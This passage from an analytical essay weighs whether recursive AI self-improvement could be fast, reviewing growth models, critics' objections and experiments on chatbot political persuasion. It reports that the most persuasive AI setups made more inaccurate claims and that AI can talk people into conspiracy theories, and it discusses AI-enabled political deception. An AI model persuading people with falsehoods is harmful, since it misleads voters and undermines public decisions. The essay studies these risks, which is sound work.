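Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If these labs responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. An elasticity that high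 makes an explosion possible.

They then changed one assumption, so that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which cost more to train every year. Research then depends on how many of these big experiments a lab can afford. The same 27 observations now gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

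We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of big experiments a lab could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. The practical difference might be small, because an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights implies a ceiling of more than 300.

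A deeper problem is that the labs increased their staff and compute together. None of them ever had a hundred times more researchers on the same chips, which is the situation the argument concerns.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, list several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or find improvements that need no experiments. The first is probably the most important, but researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction to remove the bottleneck. If they improved only once, and learned to rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many, but that number would then stay fixed while the AI workforce kept growing.

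### An experiment that would help

A lab could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

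Doubling the labour would reveal little, however. In the table above, twice the labour raises output by 33% if compute is a severe bottleneck and by 47% if the two are good substitutes. Research progress is hard to measure, so a difference that small could easily go undetected. With 100 times the labour, output would double in the first case and increase 35-fold in the second. A lab couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents.

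The trial would also have to check whether methods that work in small models still work in the largest ones, and only a few companies have enough compute to do that. A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because today's agents have weak research judgement, and a team with 100 times as many of them might fail for that reason rather than for lack of compute. Giving some teams more compute as well would help separate the two explanations.

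### How large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine r with three other uncertain quantities: the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and the productivity lost when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They define a year of progress as what better software and additional compute have together achieved per year recently, although in the explosion software would have to achieve it alone.

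According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), software and compute together have been improving AI training more than tenfold per year, so three years of progress is at least a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. In the growth model, if the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 25 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months even at r = 2. To fit them into a year at r = 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than two months. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on a large initial jump in speed, and no lab has yet automated its research fully enough to measure one. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

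### Mistakes in reading the calculations

At r = 2, the table's first five doublings take less than a year. Extending the pattern would make software infinitely efficient before month 14, which no one expects. Software has limits, so r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

The pattern could also break much earlier. The fifth doubling in that row takes one month, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Labs can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model with post-training instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how short the rounds can get. If they stop getting shorter, progress may still be faster than exponential for a while.

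A trend can also reflect progress in only one part of the work, in which case Amdahl's law again limits the overall gain. If AI can improve only a process that uses half of a training run's compute, the whole run can become at most twice as efficient.

Another mistake is to treat software efficiency as general ability. If software becomes 32 times as efficient, a lab can run 32 copies of a model instead of one, but each copy is only as capable as before. Ord points out that the standard model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. A lab could instead use the gain to train a more capable system, but estimating how much more capable it would be involves a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in efficiency might provide 1,000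 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 in efficiency to go towards making each copy more capable.

Greater ability at AI research may not carry over to other work either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate at first, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster. Other skills may depend on data that is slow to collect.

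## Weighing the objections to rapid self-improvement

Many researchers doubt that self-improvement would follow the growth model, and some of their objections matter more than others to an argument about politics. An objection that blocks the loop would defeat P2, the premise that the loop runs fast. One that only slows the loop would give institutions more time to adapt. Other objections are not about speed, but are reasons to think that fast progress inside a lab would have a limited effect on politics.

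### Whether fast growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence because fast growth usually ends. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

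Thorstad also expects AI research to keep getting harder, as drug research has. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He thinks AI systems doing the research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from who studies it.

He then examines the case for an explosion in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

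rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

where difficulty is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Let I stand for the system's intelligence, and suppose that its design effort is proportional to I. If the difficulty stays constant, the rate is proportional to I, which gives exponential growth. If the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date.

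Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that progress is getting easier. If that number keeps doubling on schedule while research effort stays the same, each unit of progress must take less effort. But Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

This is a good answer to Bostrom, but the same figures support Thorstad less than they seem to. Capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. If cumulative research grew about as fast as yearly research, each doubling of it brought about five doublings in capacity, so r was about 5. The growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and it still produces an explosion at any r above 1. Moore's law didn't lead to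 an explosion because people did the research, and better chips didn't automatically supply more researchers.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further, calling the rising difficulty of research "perhaps only a minor friction" because automation could raise research output by much more than the difficulty lowers it. That conclusion is premature, because a large boost from automation would speed up progress at first, but progress would slow again if r were below 1.

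Thorstad's point that ability grows much more slowly than computing power is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves, where exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. Chess and Go ratings understate the gains, because each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But this doesn't explain the other cases, which are a further reason to doubt that a huge gain in efficiency would bring an equally large gain in ability.

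Thorstad's arguments make a long intelligence explosion less likely, but they don't rule out a self-improvement loop. He accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the argument about political deception may need only that much progress. He also says that people who predict human extinction from AI have to show more than an ability to manipulate humans. The argument about political deception has to show only that ability.

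### Whether a mind can outgrow its environment

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea of intelligence that underlies the debate. On his website, he says the essay argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of self-improving systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly called the Singularity Institute.

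Chollet argues that intelligence develops together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving only the brain would not help, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't help if the rest of the line stays the same. He expects a superhuman brain to run into the same limits as people with exceptionally high IQs, who do not gain exceptional power over the world. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that all intelligence is suited to particular problems and that general intelligence does not exist.

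Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" include those of a world without any patterns, and we don't live in one. Suppose you have to predict the tosses of a coin that might be biased. Laplace's rule of succession sets the chance of heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. If the coin is fair, the rule soon does almost as well as always guessing 50%, and if the coin is clearly biased, it soon does better. A person is more general again, and can notice a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails that the rule would miss. One method can therefore be far more general than another in the world we have, whatever happens across all possible worlds.

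He also points to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed the best human players without studying any human games or drawing on the centuries of culture from which people learn it. But Go is a favourable example, because a computer can simulate everything that matters in it. The example doesn't show how quickly a machine could master something it cannot simulate, such as how voters will react to a message.

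Chollet's other main argument is that self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, and investors use their profits to make more profits, but obstacles grow along with the gains. He says that the resources going into science have grown exponentially while its progress has stayed linear. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially despite these obstacles. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science and blames human bureaucracies, but he doesn't defend this explanation in any detail.

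AI software has not so far followed the pattern Chollet describes, in which exponentially growing research produces only linear gains. If it had, r would have fallen towards zero, but most estimates put it near 1. The history he cites suggests that new obstacles will slow the loop, but it doesn't show that they would stop it. His point about the environment matters more for politics, where a system has to deal with people it can't simulate.

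### Friction in every round

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are already helping to improve themselves, but he expects friction to offset much of the gain. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

One reason to doubt rapid self-improvement is that AI does best when it can optimise a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better number does not always mean a more useful model. The best researchers balance many goals, and Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

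Another reason is that each extra agent adds less than the last. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert expects AI managers to hit this limit too, because similar agents tend to come up with similar ideas. Company politics also slows progress somewhat, since people still decide which projects get computing power, but he considers this a minor effect.

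In the growth model, friction can stop progress from accelerating only if it grows as the agents multiply, which Lambert expects it to do. If every round wasted 30% of the research effort, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.4 times as long, but with r above 1, each would still be shorter than the one before. Suppose instead that twice as many agents do only 1.74 times as much useful research. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 2% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. If the first took four months, five doublings would take 21 months instead of 16.

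The estimates of r already include some of this loss, because human researchers also duplicated each other's work as their numbers grew. Lambert's argument therefore requires AI agents to waste more effort than people did, which is plausible if the agents are near-copies of each other. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project can use only as much labour as its managers know how to divide up and coordinate. Methods of coordination have usually kept pace with the supply of researchers, but they might not if AI labour grew extremely fast. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show that very large teams can be productive, at least when a computer can check the result.

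Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that the hard parts of research matter as much as Lambert thinks. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he describes most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, the incremental work that Anthropic's essay also emphasises. He thinks fairly uncreative systems could advance AI by doing this work, though more slowly than creative ones. He sees a 60% or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

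In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark add that AI may eventually acquire good research judgement, just as it learned to explain jokes. They say that every capability they can measure has followed the same rising curve, though they admit that such curves could flatten. This evidence is weakest for the research that worries Lambert, which has many competing goals and is therefore hard to score. Anthropic also has an interest in the story. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the essay along with a lot of sincere belief.

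If Lambert is right, the self-improvement loop will be slower, but this is only partly reassuring about politics. He also thinks that AI may soon be able to replace most remote workers, so a campaign with access to such systems could have the equivalent of a very large staff even if the loop never accelerated.

### Data that does not exist yet

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, grants in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI might automate AI research. But he argues that this would not quickly make AI excellent at everything else, because most skills take practice, and labs lack the data to practise on and cannot get it by adding computing power.

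Programming is an exception, since the internet contains vast amounts of actual code. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to learning chess from commentary instead of games. An AI system that learned far more from each example would still need examples to learn from.

A lab could try to simulate the missing experience, but it would have to know whether the simulation was accurate. Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that improved itself against such tests might only seem to be getting better. In one of his examples, a lab cannot use a test to find out whether its new model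 would be better at becoming president, because that depends on voters.

In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported a stronger version of Reed's argument, in which the lack of data also slows AI research. Running a huge computing cluster or making advanced chips depends on know-how that nobody has written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, recording enough material would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Delays like these could add several years.

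Peter McIntyre's company builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

In his reply, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can take over AI research. He expects the lack of data to slow self-improvement after that point too, for two reasons. First, labs now improve their data largely by drawing on skilled people, but once AI surpasses those people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Second, AI learned today's methods from millions of human-written articles and programs. No such library will exist for the methods AI invents, so it may be worse at using its own methods than human ones.

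Davidson argues that these handicaps would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer, but it would still be shorter than the previous one if progress would have accelerated without the handicaps. He would be surprised if the lack of data made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

His conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same, and he has no measurements to show that it would. In the growth model at r = 1.2, a handicap that grew by about 12% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. The handicap could plausibly grow if good examples became harder to make at each new level of ability, or shrink if better systems were better at making them.

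Davidson and Reed disagree more sharply about what would happen outside AI research. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A model trained on chess cannot play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero worked for both games. He expects AI researchers to discover a method that needs no more examples than a person does, and then to apply it to ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the system would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

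Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could recognise a general method that learns as efficiently as people do, since they would lack varied real problems to test it on. Davidson suggests that they develop it on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an elaborate computer game. Success would be good evidence for Davidson's view, but no lab has yet found such a method.

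Reed's argument partly applies to political persuasion, because a system can learn what works only by testing it on people. But persuasion is much easier to learn this way than running a company for decades, because an online experiment can measure a change of opinion within minutes and a campaign can run thousands of them. The shortage of data would probably slow the self-improvement loop and delay its benefits in many fields, but it may delay persuasion less than most.

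### What researchers in the field expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though this doesn't mean they expected one. The participants disagreed widely about when one might come and how fast it would be, and the academics were more sceptical than the staff of the leading labs. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

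The sample is too small and too selective to represent the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. The interviewers found ten of these through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven through their publications on related subjects. People who consider the idea absurd were probably less likely to spend an hour talking about it. The interviews also took place before the 2026 models came out, so some participants may have changed their minds in either direction.

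The participants' reasons are more useful than the head count. Another version of the study, *AI Researchers’ Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists possible constraints from 16 of the interviews, and five participants mentioned data. Optimists and sceptics often agreed that coming up with research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two participants thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, written a year later, had much the same weakness.

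### One dominant system or many similar ones

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth, but he doubts that one of them could leave the rest of the world behind. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked how a single small project could out-innovate everyone else combined.

In Hanson's view, intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, and it depends on thousands of separate modules that each do something well, so there is no single place where an inventor could improve them all. He compares the idea of a lone superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" in his workshop. Firms that improve one module usually sell it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on the result. A project that kept its improvements secret would lose that income.

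Some of Hanson's supporting claims have aged badly. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference to an AI system. The Transformer architecture has since made a huge difference. But its inventors published it and competing labs worldwide adopted it, as we would expect from his account of shared innovation.

Labs may share less in the future. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten mentioned that a company might earn more by using its scarce computing power for its own research. But ten pointed out that companies need revenue and investors,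 which favours releasing models.

How much secrecy would matter depends on r. Suppose a rival runs the same loop four months behind the leader, learns nothing from the leader, and, like the leader, takes four months to double its software's efficiency the first time. If r is 1, the leader's software stays twice as efficient as the rival's. By the leader's tenth doubling, it is about six times as efficient if r is 1.2, and more than a hundred times as efficient if r is 2. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if r is close to 1 or ideas leak quickly, but weak if a lab can keep a highly productive loop to itself.

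In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) adds that technologies rarely advance suddenly, improve many abilities at once, or, if powerful, stay secret for long. But it would be wrong to multiply these small probabilities together, because a self-improving system might well cause both a sudden advance and a broad one.

If his objection is right, a single unrivalled deceiver is less likely, though AI as a whole would progress just as fast. The lack of a dominant deceiver would help auditors, since they could buy tools nearly as good as those of the people they were investigating. But governments, parties and lobby groups could buy them too, so auditors would have many more suspects.

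### From the laboratory to politics

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it. In slides on the same project, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, the early use of those products, and the slower changes in how people work. A gain at the first stage may take a long time to pass through the others.

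The technology publisher O'Reilly reported that Narayanan gave the example of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said that fewer than 1% of its free users and 7% of its paying users had been using them on a given day. He and Kapoor don't think that recursive self-improvement "will be an exception to these patterns". The example shows that people may be slow to change their habits when they have to choose a new tool, but a company can also switch everyone to a better model overnight.

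Self-driving cars are another of their examples. According to Transformer, developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours because safety limited how fast the cars could learn on real roads. An influence operation can be much less careful. If a false message convinces no one, the operators can change it and try again the next day.

Slow adoption of AI can both limit deception and make it harder to counter. A new medicine helps society only after regulators, doctors and patients have accepted it, but a deceptive campaign needs just one group willing to run it and an audience that already uses social media or chatbots. Most of the people who would have to adopt new tools at scale are those countering deception in newsrooms, courts and election offices. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, deceivers might benefit from AI sooner than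 auditors do.

Their objection is stronger against the claim that better deception would bring great political power. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which also depends on money, legal authority and other people's cooperation. Anthropic similarly concedes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". A deceiver who changed many minds the month after an election might have to wait years to profit, which would give the public time to discover the deception. But voters deceived just before an election would have to wait just as long to correct their mistake.

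The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more sceptical still. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance that one system will soon exceed people in all areas at close to zero. He argues that political and military decisions rest on judgement about goals and values, and that machines cannot take over this work because nothing matters to them. But he also says that language models excel at what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech meant to persuade without regard for whether it is true. Lindsay's doubts about general AI are therefore compatible with serious concern about political deception, since a machine indifferent to the truth could still be very good at persuading people.

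## Estimating how much more persuasive a more capable AI becomes

P3 is the premise that gains in AI carry over to political persuasion, including persuasion by falsehood. Researchers can test it more directly than P2 by asking people for an opinion, letting them talk with an AI model, and then asking again. These experiments leave little doubt that AI can change political opinions, but it is less clear whether a more capable AI changes them much more than a less capable one.

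### What made models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. The version published in the journal *Science* that December reports 42,357 participants, so many took part more than once. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

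Each participant rated some political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points, meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale, and the table shows how much various changes added.

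| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the effective compute, all models | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
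| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

Effective compute means the computing power used in a model's initial training. To isolate its effect, the researchers took open models of different sizes and gave them all the same further training for conversation. Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it rose by only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no gain. The spring 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although those two models are probably much larger.

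Post-training could therefore matter more than size, and a group that wants a persuasive AI may not need the most capable one. The researchers first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which hardly helped. They then built a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

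Personalisation added less than one point in every test, even when the models were given a person's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. Anthropic's essay warned of influence operations that manipulate every person differently. These results suggest that the tailoring itself would add little, at least with this kind of information.

### Newer models against campaign videos and expert humans

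Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from four companies. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds added 13.5 supporters for every 100 viewers, while a conversation with a chatbot added 20.3. These figures count people who support a policy, so they can't be compared with shifts on the 0 to 100 scale.

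On the minimum wage, the chatbots gained 13.6 people in every 100 and a video gained 5.9. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment. In both cases, a conversation of about seven turns also takes longer than a short video, which may explain some of the difference.

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 fits their conclusion, since it found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertising. But they did not test old and new models side by side, and persuasiveness did not closely follow ability in their results. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a hard exam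 of expert knowledge.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between AI and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare for about eight hours, chose the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm were 5.9 points behind the AI. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI.

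The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters. If its arguments had been better sentence by sentence, we would expect some advantage to remain. This is a reason to doubt that more intelligence alone would make models much more persuasive, since they already write faster than anyone can read.

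Newer models also did not always rank higher. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by a group that included the newer GPT-5.4. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### The disagreement about facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Telling the models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. In the experiments with debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Slowing the AI down cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

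Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat, but GPT-5 gained 11.0 people in every 100 with it, compared with 20.4 without it. They also had an AI rate the conversations for ten strategies. Naming sources and numbers had almost no relationship to changes of opinion, while urging people to take action had the strongest. This doesn't show that urging action works, because a model may do it mostly when a person already agrees.

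The two findings are compatible if more material usually helps but telling some models to supply it makes them worse at the rest of the conversation. Slowing the AI also reduced everything else it could say, so that test cannot separate the effect of facts from that of other arguments. A campaign could not assume that a method that worked on one model would work on its successor, so it would have to test each new model on people.

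### Votes, petitions and donations

Opinions on a single policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign might differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

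Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used AI to ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations added 19.7 signers per 100 people. The set-ups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added about 16 signers per 100 people.

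The petition conversations worked mainly on people who already supported the cause, so an AI might affect an election without changing many minds, by getting supporters to act. A forecast of how far AI will shift opinions would miss that effect. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so the result may not carry over to voting.

Donations fit the same pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

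### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision.

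The effect seems to fade more slowly after the early loss. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained. So a small part of the change may last quite a long time. A conversation in the final week before an election would still matter much more than one the previous winter.

### Persuasion and accuracy

P3 also requires that the gains extend to false persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. The AI rated 81% of the claims accurate, and professional fact-checkers broadly agreed with its ratings on a sample. However, accuracy tended to fall when the researchers made the models more persuasive.

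The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When researchers told the newer model to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made open models slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, it averaged 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with about one overall.

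Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because models run out of solid facts when they try to supply many of them quickly. Accuracy does not have to fall as models improve. Among the open models with the same further training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

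But audiences offer little protection against false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt it had lied to them. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Training a model only to persuade therefore does not reward accuracy.

Telling a model to be truthful may not be enough either. In a comment on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

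Most of these conversations were about policies. Thomas Costello and colleagues' experiments, cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, give more direct evidence about false beliefs, because they showed that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Today's models can therefore already persuade people of falsehoods, but we don't know how much better their successors will be at it.

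### Extending the trend

The 2025 experiments give a simple formula for the extra persuasion from a larger model:

extra points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in effective compute)

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The growth model's first five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. If that has the same effect as 32 times the training compute, the gain is 1.59 × 1.505, or about 2.4 points. The table shows results for each group of models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

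| Increase in effective compute | All models | Open models with the same further training | Models with developers' own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) |
| 32 times | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) | 2.8 (2.1 to 3.4) | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) |
| 1,000 times | 4.8 (3.2 to 6.4) | 5.5 (4.3 to 6.8) | 1.0 (−3.5 to 5.6) |

A 32-fold increase would raise the average effect from 9.4 points to 11.8. Even a thousandfold increase, which takes just over a year in the growth model at r = 2, would raise it to about 14. To gain 10 points from scale alone, a model would need about two million times the compute. On this evidence, a rapid rise in software efficiency would not produce a comparably large rise in persuasion per conversation.

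However, the operators could use the same gain to hold more conversations. If they ran 32 copies of the old model and found enough listeners, they could produce 32 times as much persuasion in total. Using the gain to improve each conversation would produce only about 1.25 times as much. Someone judging P3 has to decide whether the number of conversations or the skill in each one matters, since more conversations could strain the auditors even if skill didn't improve.

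### Why the estimate could be too low

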